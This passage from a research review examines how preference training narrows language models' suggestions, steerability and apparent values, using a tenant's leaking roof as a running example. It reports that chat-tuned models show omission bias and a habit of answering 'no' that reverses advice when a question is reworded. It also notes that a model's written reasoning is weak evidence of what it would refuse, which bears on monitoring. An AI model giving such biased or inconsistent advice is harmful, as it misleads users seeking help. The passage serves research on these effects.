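A final experiment gave GPT-4 short descriptions to rate. One described a teacher who captivates her class, marks work very quickly and inspires every student to succeed. On a scale from 0 to 7, GPT-4 gave her 1 for being average, 7 for being ideal and 6.7 for being a good or typical example of a high-school teacher. Across eight categories, such as dogs, hospitals and holidays, the rating for being a good or typical example was on the same side of the average rating as the ideal rating for 39 of 46 descriptions. The result suggests that GPT-4's idea of a typical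 teacher is partly an idea of a good one. This could affect what it writes when someone asks for a story about a teacher, though the experiment did not test that.

### Predicting what people do in games

If post-training moves a model towards ideals, it may make the model worse at predicting ordinary behaviour. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) tested this in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* by comparing 120 base models with their post-trained versions on 10,050 decisions that people had made in multi-round games.

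In one game, a seller learns whether a product is good and sends the buyer a message, and the buyer decides whether to pay. The seller profits from every sale, even when the product is bad, and so has an incentive to lie. Over 20 rounds, the buyer can learn whether to trust the seller. In other games, players divide money that loses value each round, negotiate a price, or repeatedly choose whether to cooperate.

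The researchers gave each model the record of a person's game up to a decision and took the model's probabilities for the possible next words, such as "accept" and "reject". They measured how well these probabilities correlated with what people did. The base model predicted better than its post-trained counterpart in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. It also predicted better about five times as often as the post-trained model when both received the same plain prompt, and when both received the post-trained model's chat format.

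The result reversed in simpler situations. Post-trained models won about four times as often on games with a single round and about twice as often on choices between two lotteries. They also did better on the first round of the longer games. Shapira and colleagues' explanation is that post-training teaches models how people should behave, which predicts simple choices fairly well but works poorly once players start to reward and punish each other for earlier moves.

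The word "normative" covers two different ideals here. The researchers expected post-training to favour fair and cooperative behaviour, because raters approve of it. As evidence, they report that post-trained models' predictions in single-round games were closer to the Nash equilibrium, in which neither player could do better by changing only their own move. But in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the equilibrium is for both players to betray each other, so predictions that move towards equilibrium may reflect textbook game theory more than the conduct raters like.

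Greater confidence is another possible cause. A model that assigns 99% probability to one move will predict badly when people are divided, whatever its values are. Preference training can exaggerate an option's small lead, which fits this explanation, but greater confidence does not easily explain why post-trained models did better in the simpler cases.

About half the possible comparisons are also missing, because the researchers excluded a pair if either model gave too little probability to the permitted answers or if both models predicted people poorly. They report that the base models' advantage holds with other cut-offs. But all of these games supply the possible moves, so the results are about choosing options, not proposing them.

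### Advice on moral dilemmas

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, studied the choices that models recommend. Their first study, as described in the preprint *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, compared GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3 with a representative US sample of 285 people on 22 dilemmas. The models either gave advice or answered as if they were participants.

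In dilemmas that set self-interest against other people's interests, the models were more altruistic than people. In moral dilemmas they usually favoured doing nothing, and more strongly than people did. This is called omission bias, a preference for harm through inaction over harm through action. A second study also found omission bias, and found that most of the models, though not GPT-4o, tended to answer "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that both biases persisted in more realistic dilemmas, where people showed neither.

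A bias towards inaction is easy to confuse with a bias towards answering "no", because "no" often means doing nothing. Researchers can separate the two by asking about the same act in two ways. Suppose someone asks whether to report a colleague, and a model says no 90% of the time. When the person asks whether to stay silent, the model says yes 50% of the time. Averaged over the two questions, the model recommends silence 70% of the time, which is a 20-point lean towards inaction. It also answers "no" 70% of the time, which is a 20-point lean towards that word.

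Only the lean towards inaction could be a moral view. Many people think that causing harm is worse than allowing it, and a developer might want a cautious assistant. But if a model answers "no" both when asked whether to report the colleague and when asked whether to stay silent, its answers contradict each other about what the person should do. Someone who saw only one of the two questions could easily mistake this tendency to answer "no" for a moral principle.

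Cheung and colleagues also compared a chat-tuned version of Llama 3.1 with its base version. The chat-tuned version was strongly biased towards inaction and towards answering "no", but the base version was not. Chat tuning therefore probably caused these biases in this model, though the comparison does not show whether training on example answers or on preference labels was responsible. The evidence is weaker if the base version barely followed the questions, because it would then have appeared unbiased anyway.

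Small changes of format can alter results like these. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that replacing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' judgements, and that the way earlier studies presented the options had distorted their findings. Cheung and colleagues asked each question in opposite ways, which guards against a preference for answering "no" but not against every effect of format.

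These dilemmas also measure what a model chooses rather than which options it proposes, because each question names the act. A model that advises against reporting a colleague might still list reporting as an option, and it might never suggest talking to the colleague first.

### When a default is value-laden

*A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025), a web summary of the work on glubbing, recommends treating a model's raw samples "as opinions with a moral tilt". This is reasonable as a warning that a default may have a lean the user did not ask for, but it goes too far if it means that the lean reveals what the model values. An answer of 3.7 calories is far below any ideal, and advice that reverses when a question is reworded does not express a stable opinion.

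Under a stricter standard, a default is value-laden if it would change when the options became better or worse but their frequency stayed the same. GPT-4's glubbing answers are at least partly value-laden by this standard, since its samples shifted with the best grade when the researchers moved it. The evidence for ideals learned in training is weaker. The results for the 500 quantities suggest that models' answers are pulled toward such ideals, that most of this pull comes from pretraining, and that post-training adds a modest amount. But lopsided quantities and careless answers could partly explain each finding.

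None of these experiments changed only the values that a model learned in preference training while keeping everything else the same. Researchers could do this with two copies of a model trained on texts about an invented activity. They would train one copy on preference labels that favour large amounts of the activity and the other on labels that favour small amounts, then ask both how much of it people do, with no grades in the prompt. A difference between the answers would show that preference labels can change a model's estimate of what is normal as well as its evaluation of what is good.

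Plans would need a different version of the test because they do not lie on a single scale. For the leaking roof, the training texts could describe tenants writing letters, requesting inspections and withholding rent, with each action appearing equally often. The labels could then reward one of these actions in questions that name all three. Researchers would check whether the model still proposed the other two when a new tenant asked what to do. This would test how choosing affects proposing, which the experiments on games and moral dilemmas treat separately.

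## Whether missing options are lost or only unexpressed

A model that never suggests withholding rent when the tenant with the leaking roof asks for advice might suggest it if she asks for ten things that tenants in her position have tried. In that case, training has made the option rare in reply to one kind of request, but she can still get it by asking differently.

Another model might leave out withholding rent even when she asks for the most confrontational advice possible, but correctly pick it as the most confrontational option from a list she provides. A third might pick a polite letter from the same list, and she would have trouble getting that model to suggest withholding rent even if she described exactly what she wanted. All three models answer an ordinary request in the same way, so distinguishing them requires a different question.

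### Asking for several answers with their probabilities

Verbalized sampling, a method proposed by Zhang and colleagues, tests whether a different request brings out missing options. It needs no training and no access to the model's internal probabilities:

1. The user asks for several answers in one reply, usually five, with a probability for each.
2. The model writes the answers and puts a number beside each one.
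3. The user reads them all, or a program draws one at random according to those numbers.
4. To collect more answers, the user repeats the request.

When asked for a coffee joke in this way, a model gave five different jokes with probabilities from 0.18 down to 0.07, which add up to only 0.62. The model writes these numbers as part of its text, and they need not match its real token probabilities.

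To explain why this should help, Zhang and colleagues imagine a model so narrow that it always gives its single most probable reply. It gives the same joke every time it is asked for one. When asked for five, it always gives the same list, but drawing from that list at random produces each joke a fifth of the time. If the list includes probabilities, the draws can be weighted to reflect how common each joke is. If every stated probability is within some margin of the base model's, the frequency of each answer will also be within that margin of its probability under the base model.

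This argument shows what a model could do if the probabilities it wrote were accurate. Zhang and colleagues checked them on one simple task. They asked models for US states and compared the results with how often each state appears as an answer in a large collection of web pages. For GPT-4.1, the distance from the web frequencies (a KL divergence, where zero is a perfect match) was 0.54 when it named one state at a time, 0.44 when it listed them all and 0.14 when it added probabilities to the list. Claude 4 Sonnet's results were similar. Both models listed all 50 states, so the states missing from their usual answers were not lost.

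The main tests covered poems, stories and jokes from several commercial and open models, with 30 answers per prompt from each model. The scores below are based on the average distance between the answers' embeddings, where 100 would mean completely unrelated answers.

| Task | One answer per request | List of five | List of five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
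| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Zhang and colleagues' headline result, a gain of 1.6 to 2.1 times in creative writing, compares the last column with the first. The plain list accounts for most of that gain, nearly 90% for jokes and about 60% for stories. Human raters saw little difference between the two kinds of list for jokes (2.93 and 3.01 on the four-point scale) and a clearer one for poems (2.07 and 2.39).

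Quality scores from a language model judge fell by one to three points out of 100. Larger models gained more variety and lost less quality than smaller ones. Users can also ask for answers with a probability below some threshold, such as 0.01. In tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash, lower thresholds gave more varied answers. But making Olmo 3's reasoning models answer without written reasoning restored little variety.

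Zhang and colleagues compared the result with a base model by testing the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model after each training stage. Responses to single requests lost much of their diversity during supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Verbalized sampling preserved more diversity at every stage and recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity.

That figure comes from one model family, and it compares the amount of variety, not particular answers. A post-trained model could reach two-thirds of the base model's score with jokes the base model would never produce. The remaining third might be options the model has lost, bad answers not worth recovering, or options a different prompt would elicit.

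Changing the request also doesn't bring out answers that a model has been trained to withhold. On 353 harmful prompts, six models refused 98.2% of direct requests and 97.5% of requests that used verbalized sampling. This is good for safety, but it also means that asking for a longer list is a poor way to find those answers.

### Why a higher temperature does less

Raising the temperature flattens the model's existing distribution for the same request. If each state is a single token, the model that answers California 95% of the time, Texas 4.8% and Ohio 0.2% would answer them about 79%, 18% and 4% of the time at a temperature of 2. A state that started with a one-in-a-million chance would still come up less than once in a thousand requests. Asking for a list of states is much more effective than raising the temperature.

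If answers are equally useful, temperature could in principle undo the narrowing completely. In that case, the formula for typicality bias raises each answer's base probability to a power, and a temperature equal to that power would reverse the change. But this works only if the temperature applies to whole answers, and it usually applies to one token at a time. Temperature also can't make an option the most common again once another has overtaken it, because flattening a distribution never changes the order.

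Experiments suggest that raising the temperature is not enough to restore the missing options. It did not make West and Potts's post-trained models as random as their base models, and Slocum and colleagues got better results by changing the training objective. Neither result rules out that some sampling setting could work. Zhang and colleagues found that verbalized sampling kept its advantage over single requests and plain lists when they varied the temperature and the rules for excluding unlikely tokens, and that it could be combined with these settings.

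### Training a model to favour one side

Verbalized sampling shows that many missing options are still available. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) studied whether training can make an option hard to get even on request. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, they trained models to favour one side of a disagreement and tested them during training.

The researchers used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. The questions cover six dimensions from Geert Hofstede's research on national cultures: acceptance of hierarchy, the individual versus the group, tolerance of uncertainty, achievement versus care, long-term versus short-term goals, and indulgence versus restraint. For each dimension, they trained one copy of a model towards each side, making 12 runs in total. They held out all questions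 about work and family, and a third of the rest, for testing.

The starting models were GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4. All three went through supervised fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 mini also through DPO, and Llama 3.1 also through RLHF. At each checkpoint, the researchers put the same question in several ways:

- **Default:** the prompt asks which option the model would choose and names no perspective.
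- **Steering:** the prompt states a principle, such as putting personal choice first, and tells the model to follow it without exception. A question counts as steerable only if the model picks the matching answer for both sides.
- **Recognition:** the prompt states the principle and asks which answer fits it better, adding that this is not a question about the model's own preference. Again, the model must be right for both sides.

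A model that always picks the same answer scores zero on steering and recognition. The researchers also removed the options and had the model explain its view in a few sentences, and another language model placed that view on a scale from 1 to 7.

The table gives Llama 3.1's results on unseen questions, averaged over the 12 runs. The last column gives the same models' results after another round of training on recognition questions alone.

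| Measure | Before training | After supervised fine-tuning | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Steerable to both sides | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognises both answers | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Free text: default (7 = fully on the trained side) | 4.00 | 6.09 | 5.44 |
| Free text: follows the instruction (7 = fully) | 6.28 | 5.85 | 6.63 |

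Dierking and colleagues call the change in the first row "default collapse", meaning that a model's unprompted answers concentrate on one perspective. It happened early in the first of three passes through the training questions. Steerability had fallen to 27% after 48 of more than 1,300 updates. The results were almost the same for work and family, which the training did not cover, so the models had learned to favour a value and not just a set of answers.

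These results do not describe a deployed assistant, because developers train on many goals at once and few would reward the same side of a cultural disagreement every time. Dierking and colleagues chose such one-sided training to isolate its effect, and they ran each configuration only once. Most of the tests also supply both options, so they measure whether a model will select an option on request rather than whether it would propose one it wasn't given. But the researchers cite earlier work by Taylor Sorensen and colleagues, who found released instruction-tuned models less steerable than their base models on a broad set of tasks. Some loss of steerability may therefore occur in ordinary post-training too.

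### More pressure, less steerability

More updates or a weaker KL penalty, meaning a smaller β, can increase training pressure (Dierking and colleagues report the inverse of β). With DPO, the default collapsed almost completely at every setting from β = 2 to β = 0.05. Steerability stayed above 80% at β = 2 but fell below 25% at β = 0.05, a value within the range that developers typically use. A model with a narrow default may or may not, therefore, be able to take the other side.

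With RLHF, the models' default depended on β. They picked the trained side for 52% of questions at β = 0.2, 69% at β = 0.05 and 92% at β = 0.001. Multiple-choice steerability fell during training at every value of β, and fell faster at smaller values.

Steerability also fell in the free-text answers as RLHF went on but, contrary to this pattern, the runs with a stronger penalty tended to end up less steerable. The score for following instructions was 4.31 at β = 0.1 and 5.38 at β = 0.001. This is probably because the researchers calculated the penalty only from the relative probabilities of the two listed answers, so it did not limit changes in the rest of the model's behaviour. At β = 0.1, the models put only 13% of their probability on the letters A and B when asked to choose one, compared with over 90% before training. Some of the apparent loss of steerability may therefore be more general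 damage.

To simulate a minority view in the RLHF runs, the researchers reversed the preferred answer for a quarter of the training questions, as if 25% of raters held the opposite value. The reward models still scored the majority's answer higher on nearly all questions, including unseen ones. At β = 0.001, the trained model chose the majority's answer 93% of the time, about the same as with unanimous labels. With a 55/45 split, it did so 70% of the time.

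### Unable or unwilling

When steering fails, either the model cannot tell which answer matches the requested principle, or it can tell but still does not give that answer. Dierking and colleagues found that most failures were of the first kind. In their table, the fully fine-tuned Llama models recognised both answers to 11% of questions but were steerable on only 0.9%. As a rough estimate, then, the models could still match each answer to its principle in about a tenth of the failures, and only those failures look like refusals.

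However, a model may fail the recognition test without having lost the distinction. The test uses the same kind of scenario and the same pair of answers as the training. If a model has learned to pick the cautious answer whenever it sees such a pair, it will pick it whatever the prompt asks, so it will fail both the steering and recognition tests.

The free-text results support this explanation. After 1,314 updates, the Llama models were steerable on just 0.7% of multiple-choice questions. But when the researchers removed the options and told the models to take the untrained side, their answers still leaned toward that side, averaging 4.89 where 4 is neutral. The models could still argue for an option they would no longer select. This ability had weakened, since the average was 6.28 at the start of training, and it recovered only slightly, to 5.12, by the end. GPT-4.1 mini kept its free-text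 steerability through most of supervised fine-tuning and lost some of it at the last two checkpoints.

A model can also be steerable on questions where, by this test's measure, it doesn't recognise both answers. Before training, Llama was steerable on 88% of questions but recognised both answers on only 76%, so at least half of the questions it failed to recognise were steerable anyway. The two measures also moved in opposite directions in a smaller experiment with political survey questions on which most very liberal Democrats and most very conservative Republicans disagree. Fine-tuning towards one group's answers lowered average steerability from 46% to 31%, while recognition rose from 13% to 33%.

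### What recognition training restores

The last column of the table is the strongest evidence that the options were not lost. Dierking and colleagues took the collapsed Llama models and trained them only to say which answer fits a stated principle, using principles from both sides. After a small number of updates, recognition and steerability both passed 90% on unseen questions, although the training included no instructions to take a side. The training was also effective on questions about work and family. On the political questions, steerability rose to 66%, well above its starting level.

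The models mostly kept the default from their earlier training. In 10 of the 12 runs, the model still picked the trained side for at least 92% of questions. The clearest exception was the model trained to favour short-term goals, which afterwards favoured them for only 35% of questions. A developer could apparently keep a chosen default and still let users override it.

The experiment does not show that the loss of recognition caused the loss of steerability, as the researchers acknowledge. Their recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, so the extra training may just have taught the models to resume reading the stated principle instead of answering by habit. The multiple-choice figures also need some caution, because seven of the 12 final models put less than 20% of their probability on the two answer letters. In the other five, which kept at least half of their probability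 on those letters, average steerability was still 95%. The free-text scores count only valid answers, and in one run just 21% of answers were valid.

This suggests that an option can be very hard to get from a model and still be easy to restore with a little more training. The tenant cannot retrain the model, so an option that no reasonable request brings out is effectively lost to her.

### Setting how often each stance appears

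Recognition training leaves the default narrow. To widen the default itself, Dierking and colleagues propose stance-distribution matching, in which the developer decides how often each stance should appear on questions where people reasonably disagree. The training objective gets a third term:

J(π) = average reward − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) − λ KL(p ‖ q)

Here p is how often the model takes each stance, q is the developer's target, and λ is the weight given to matching it. For a single request, the ideal model takes stance s with probability

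p*(s) ∝ p_RLHF(s)^(β/(β+λ)) × q(s)^(λ/(β+λ))

where p_RLHF is the result of standard training. The solution is thus a compromise between what standard training would produce and what the developer asked for, and a larger λ moves it towards the target.

In the earlier 60/40 example, standard training with β = 0.1 produces A 98% of the time. With an even target, λ = 0.1 lowers this to 88%, and λ = 1 to 59%. If λ stays at 1, A cannot rise above 60% however small β becomes, whereas under the standard objective B would vanish as β shrinks.

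The target affects only the balance between stances. Within each stance, the ideal model distributes its answers exactly as it would under standard training, so it could still repeat one argument every time it argues for A and another every time it argues for B.

One language model judges which prompts involve the chosen dimension, and another places each sampled answer on the seven-point scale. The researchers tried this in two runs, each with a reward for one side of one dimension and a target distribution for another. In the first run, the share of answers on the achievement side, which was rewarded, rose from 43% to 97%, while the distance between the model's stances on hierarchy and their target fell from 0.58 to 0.24. In the second, the distance fell from 1.12 to 0.67. The researchers attribute this proportionally smaller improvement to a conflict between the two goals, because many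 questions involved both dimensions and the reward pushed answers away from the target. They used the same judge to guide the training and measure the results, and they did not test whether the method preserves steerability.

The version they trained also matches the target across all relevant prompts together, because estimating the balance for each prompt separately would take too many samples. A model could therefore meet an even target by always taking one side on half the questions and the other side on the rest, in which case everyone who asked the same question would get the same stance.

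## What a narrow option set reveals or hides about learned values

If a model never suggests that the tenant with the leaking roof withhold rent, it may have learned to disapprove of rent strikes, or it may leave out the option without having any view of it. The mathematics of preference training gives the first explanation some support, because in the ideal case the options that become rarer relative to others are the ones that scored worse. But economists have shown that an observer can infer little from choices alone when a decision-maker may leave out options it has no view of.

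### Working back from probabilities to rewards

Someone who knows a model's probabilities before and after preference training can run the formula for the ideal model backwards, using the same relation that DPO relies on. For two options A and B,

r(A) − r(B) = β [log(π(A)/π_ref(A)) − log(π(B)/π_ref(B))]

The reward gap is β times the difference in how far training moved the two log-probabilities. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) calls β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) a model's "induced reward", the reward for which that model would be the ideal result. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that the derivation makes no assumptions about the reward, so it holds for raters' true preferences as well as for a learned reward model.

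Suppose that before preference training, a model suggests a letter to the landlord 10% of the time and withholding rent another 10%. Afterwards it suggests the letter 60% of the time and withholding rent 0.1%. The log-probability of the letter has risen by 1.79 (a factor of 6) and that of withholding rent has fallen by 4.61 (a factor of 100), so the gap between them has grown by 6.40. Multiplying this by β = 0.1 gives a reward gap of 0.64. Under the Bradley-Terry model, about 65% of raters would prefer the letter.

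The model now suggests the letter 600 times as often as withholding rent, although about a third of raters would have chosen withholding rent. The change correctly shows which option the raters favoured, but greatly overstates how strongly they favoured it.

The estimate depends heavily on β. The same change in probabilities could come from an almost even split among raters or from near-unanimity:

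| β | Inferred reward gap | Raters who prefer the letter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.40 | 99.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.64 | 65% |
| 0.01 | 0.064 | 52% |

An observer who doesn't know β can therefore infer the direction of the preference but not its strength.

Without the reference model, it is uncertain even which of two options earned the higher reward. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) stresses that a high reward makes an answer more probable only relative to its probability under the reference model. Suppose preference training lowers council inspections from 60% of a model's suggestions to 30% and raises tenants' meetings from 1% to 20%. The model still suggests inspections more often, but meetings earned the higher reward. With β = 0.1, the reward gap is 0.37, and about 59% of raters would prefer a meeting.

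The reference model must also be the copy from just before preference training. An observer who used the base model instead would attribute the effects of supervised fine-tuning to raters' preferences. The formula would not expose this mistake, because it produces an induced reward for any pair of models, even if neither was trained on comparisons between answers.

Rare options are hard to measure by sampling. If a model suggests withholding rent 0.1% of the time, a thousand requests have a 37% chance of never producing that suggestion. But a small β also reduces the effect of errors in the estimated rate. If the true rate were 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the inferred share of raters who prefer the letter would rise only from 65% to 70%.

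The calculation also assumes that training came close to its optimum, so it underestimates preferences if training stopped early. If the log-probabilities had moved only half as far as they should, the true reward gap in the first example would be 1.28, and 78% of raters would prefer the letter.

Typicality bias can also distort the result. Suppose the original base model suggested letters ten times as often as withholding rent, even though fine-tuning later made the two equally common. If the typicality bias of 0.57 applied to whole options, familiarity alone would add 1.31 to the letter's reward, twice the inferred gap of 0.64. Raters would then have thought withholding rent more useful. (The real contribution could be much smaller, because 0.57 is a per-token estimate.)

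Finally, the calculation recovers the reward that shaped the model, which need not be a goal the model pursues. A model could learn a habit of answering housing questions with a letter, or it could learn to look for whatever is most likely to get the roof repaired. Both could produce the same probabilities on the training requests. They would produce different probabilities when a letter obviously could not work, such as when the landlord has left the country and given no address.

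### Options that were never considered

The traditional way to infer preferences from behaviour is to assume that someone who chooses one available option over another prefers it. *Revealed Attention* (Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, 2012) points out that this works only if the person noticed both. Someone who looks only at the first page of search results may choose the best item there, even though they would have preferred one on the second page.

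Their example has three options and can be adapted to the tenant. When all three are available, she chooses a letter. When only two are available, she chooses a letter over an inspection, an inspection over withholding rent, and withholding rent over a letter. The choices between pairs form a cycle, but at least two different stable preferences could explain all her choices if she sometimes overlooks an option.

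| Available options | Her choice | What she notices if she likes withholding rent best | What she notices if she likes it least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter, inspection, withholding rent | Letter | Letter, inspection | All three |
| Letter, inspection | Letter | Both | Both |
| Inspection, withholding rent | Inspection | Inspection only | Both |
| Letter, withholding rent | Withholding rent | Both | Withholding rent only |

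In both explanations, she prefers a letter to an inspection. Masatlioglu and colleagues prove that an observer can infer this much by assuming only that removing an option she hasn't noticed doesn't change which others she notices. She switches from the letter to withholding rent when the inspection is no longer available, so she must have noticed the inspection when it was available. She chose the letter anyway.

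This method works only when removing an unchosen option changes the choice. Masatlioglu and colleagues note that if someone's choices are perfectly consistent, an observer cannot tell whether they compared every option or noticed only the one they chose. Likewise, if a model suggests the same thing every time, an observer cannot tell whether it compared that suggestion with any others.

Variation in a model's answers does not by itself reveal what the model prefers. *Revealed Attentional Interference* (2026) explains that any pattern of choice probabilities is compatible with any preference if the decision-maker may notice only one option at a time. A model that suggests a letter 98% of the time and an inspection 2% of the time might rank inspections higher but rarely consider them. *A Random Attention Model* (2017) draws the same conclusion, so it restricts how attention can change between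 sets of options before inferring preferences.

*Revealed Preference Analysis Under Limited Attention* (2022) objects that considering only one option involves no comparison, and assumes that people consider at least two. Every choice between two options would then reveal a preference, and no stable preference could explain the tenant's circular choices. The assumption is reasonable for a shopper but less safe for a language model, which can write "send a letter" one token at a time without necessarily comparing complete plans.

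A model's values may also affect which options it considers. If so, it may never consider withholding rent because its training made that option seem improper. The omission alone would not be enough to show this.

Omitting an option has the same effect on the user whatever the cause. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026) uses the term "generated set" for the few products that a model names when a consumer asks what to buy. A consumer is unlikely to choose a brand missing from this set unless they already know it. Preference training can have the same limitation, because raters who compare only answers that a model has written don't judge options the model never proposes.

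Value tests that supply the options have the opposite limitation, since they measure only choosing. Proposing and choosing can also influence each other. When Blumer had models generate items and then choose between them, the categories the models used to generate the items influenced their choices.

Someone who reads a model's written reasoning faces a similar problem. If the reasoning compares a letter with an inspection and favours the letter, the reader learns something about those two options. If it never mentions withholding rent, the model may have rejected the idea without writing it down, or the idea may never have arisen. For the same reason, reasoning that never mentions deceiving the landlord is weak evidence that the model would refuse to do so.

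### Supplying the missing option

A researcher can separate these cases by giving the model an open request, then adding the missing option to the model's proposals and asking it to choose among them. If the model chooses the added option, a lower ranking does not explain why it originally left that option out.

A refusal is harder to interpret. The model may rank the option lower, or it may have learned to pick a familiar answer whatever else is available, as Dierking and colleagues' fine-tuned models did. Shuffling and rewording the options would help to distinguish these explanations. Adding an irrelevant option in some trials would help to test whether the model favours anything new. Even with these checks, listing "withhold rent" as an option may suggest to the model that the user finds it acceptable.

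Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, ran a related experiment with 307 moral dilemmas. About half came from film plots and called for advice, and in the rest an AI system had to act. Each dilemma had two opposing options. The researchers added a compromise that kept an important aim from each side, and a "reframed" option that changed the problem, for example by involving someone the original options ignored.

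Five people judged each dilemma, and 15 models chose among the same options in shuffled order. Compromises were the most common choice among people and most models, often ahead of both original options. But for the models, this result depended on who wrote the new options. People with postgraduate training wrote them for 164 dilemmas, and GPT-5 wrote them for the other 143. The table shows how often people and models chose each kind of option.

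| | Human-written compromise | Either human-written addition | GPT-5-written compromise | Either GPT-5-written addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34.8% | 60.4% | 37.8% | 62.2% |
| Average of 15 models | 25.9% | 41.0% | 52.1% | 82.0% |

Choosing at random would select the compromise 25% of the time and one of the two additions 50% of the time. When people wrote the additions, the models chose one of the two original options 59% of the time, an average of 29.5% each, which is more often than they chose the compromise. The models' overall preference for compromises therefore came from the ones GPT-5 wrote, while people liked both those and the ones written by people.

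The other models showed a gap of about the same size, so GPT-5 was not just favouring its own work. The two sets of additions belonged to different dilemmas, which might explain some of the difference. But people's choices hardly differed between the sets, so GPT-5's additions are unlikely to have been much better. Choi and colleagues say they cannot rule out that models share a preference for a certain style. If they do, a model might refuse a plan in a tenant's words and accept the same plan in its own, so a supply-the-option test should try both wordings.

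The paper also reports that models agreed with people more often when people chose one of the additions. This agreement was no stronger than on the original options after accounting for how often the models chose additions overall. When people chose an addition, the models also chose one 69% of the time in the advice dilemmas and 65% in the others. When people chose an original option, the models did so about 50% of the time. Because the models chose an addition in about 60% of all dilemmas, choices unrelated to people's would still have matched about 60% of the additions and 40% of the original options.

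Extra options also changed which values the models seemed to favour. Another model classified each chosen option by the value it expressed. In the advice dilemmas, adding the two options reduced the share of choices that expressed freedom by 4.4 to 7.5 percentage points in the seven models reported in detail, but by only 0.8 points among people. A test with two options could therefore give quite a different estimate of how much a model values freedom than a test with four.

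The models could also write good alternatives themselves. Evaluators compared compromises by GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen 3.5 122B with human-written ones for the same dilemmas. Each model's compromises won 57% or 58% of their comparisons, while human-written ones won 29%. Among reframed options, GPT-5's won 68% and human-written ones won 24%.

The models' advantage was smaller on practicality, which evaluators judged without anyone trying the plans. When they considered only whether a reframed option was feasible, GPT-5 won 44% of comparisons, about the same as people (43%), while Claude won 59% and Qwen 34%.

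These results concern what models can write when a prompt specifies the kind of alternative. They don't show that a model would offer a compromise to someone who presented only two options. Each model wrote only one alternative of each kind per dilemma, so the study doesn't measure how many different ones a model could produce.

### Forced choices and open answers

If the same values governed a model's choices and its open answers, its questionnaire results should predict what it writes. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested this with eight open models in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*. The models completed two standard questionnaires, which gave each model a ranking of ten values such as security, tradition and power. The researchers then calculated the probability each model assigned to 520 possible responses to real requests for advice, opinions and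 ideas. Earlier work had established which values people associated with those responses.

A model's value rankings on the two questionnaires had an average correlation of 0.74, but their correlations with the ranking based on its response probabilities were only 0.31 and 0.28. The correlation between the longer questionnaire and the response probabilities varied widely by model. It was 0.72 for the largest Qwen 2.5 model tested and −0.08 for the smaller Qwen 3 model. Power ranked higher in the response probabilities than in the longer questionnaire for all eight models, and hedonism ranked lower.

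A likely reason is that the questions make it obvious which value they measure, so a model can give a socially desirable answer. When Song and colleagues disguised the questions' purpose, the models' answers to questions about the same value became less consistent. People's questionnaire answers did help predict which of the 520 responses they identified with, so the two tests are at least partly related.

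The response probabilities are still an imperfect measure of what a model would propose, because the researchers supplied the responses. The scores are also not compared with a reference model's, so a value could rank high because the responses expressing it use common phrases, even if training never favoured it. Correcting for length changed some correlations, but the gap between the two kinds of test remained.

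Other studies disagree about how the test format affects results. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, concludes that models' questionnaire results often differ from the values they express in open conversation. *GYROval* (2026) calls the direction of the effect disputed and cites Moore and colleagues, who found that models were relatively consistent across multiple-choice and open questions.

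Forced choices can also create preferences that a model doesn't otherwise express. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to choose between pairs of abstract values and between actions in specific dilemmas. They used each set of choices to rank 16 values, then measured how well the two rankings agreed. In some versions, the models could also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends".

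When neutral answers were available for the abstract questions, models used them between 48% and 100% of the time. With those answers excluded, the remaining preferences predicted forced choices in the dilemmas better. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to 0.7. But when models could also answer neutrally in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because too few definite choices remained for a reliable ranking.

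Many of the original preferences may therefore have existed only because the model had to pick a side. But "Depends" could be a habit learned in training, like the tendency to answer "no" to moral questions. If so, a model that often gives this answer might still have a preference that would show in its advice.

A consistent ranking of options is not enough to establish what a model values. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) used seven models' choices between pairs of outcomes to estimate a single ranking for each model in each subject area. These rankings correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of further choices, but the paper's subtitle, *A Utility-Behavior Gap in Large Language Models*, indicates that preferences in such tests do not always carry over to behaviour. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) tested behaviour more directly by having 20 models perform the tasks they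 chose. The models had similar preferences, including a liking for explaining concepts, but they chose from tasks the researchers supplied.

Open answers can also mislead if the prompt names the value being measured. Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, compared the values a model expresses without instructions with those it expresses when told to prioritise a particular value. They collected both kinds of answer to real users' questions and separated the answers that expressed a given value from those that didn't. They then subtracted the average internal activity of one group from that of the other to get a direction in the model's activity associated with the value.

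The directions for prompted and unprompted expression partly overlapped, and adding either one to a model's activity made the model express the value more strongly. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the unprompted direction raised questionnaire scores by an average of 1.74 on a six-point scale, about 35% of the range, but raised scores for free answers by only 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 10, about 10% of the range. The comparison is rough because the scoring methods differed, but it suggests that a questionnaire can show a large change in values when open answers change much less.

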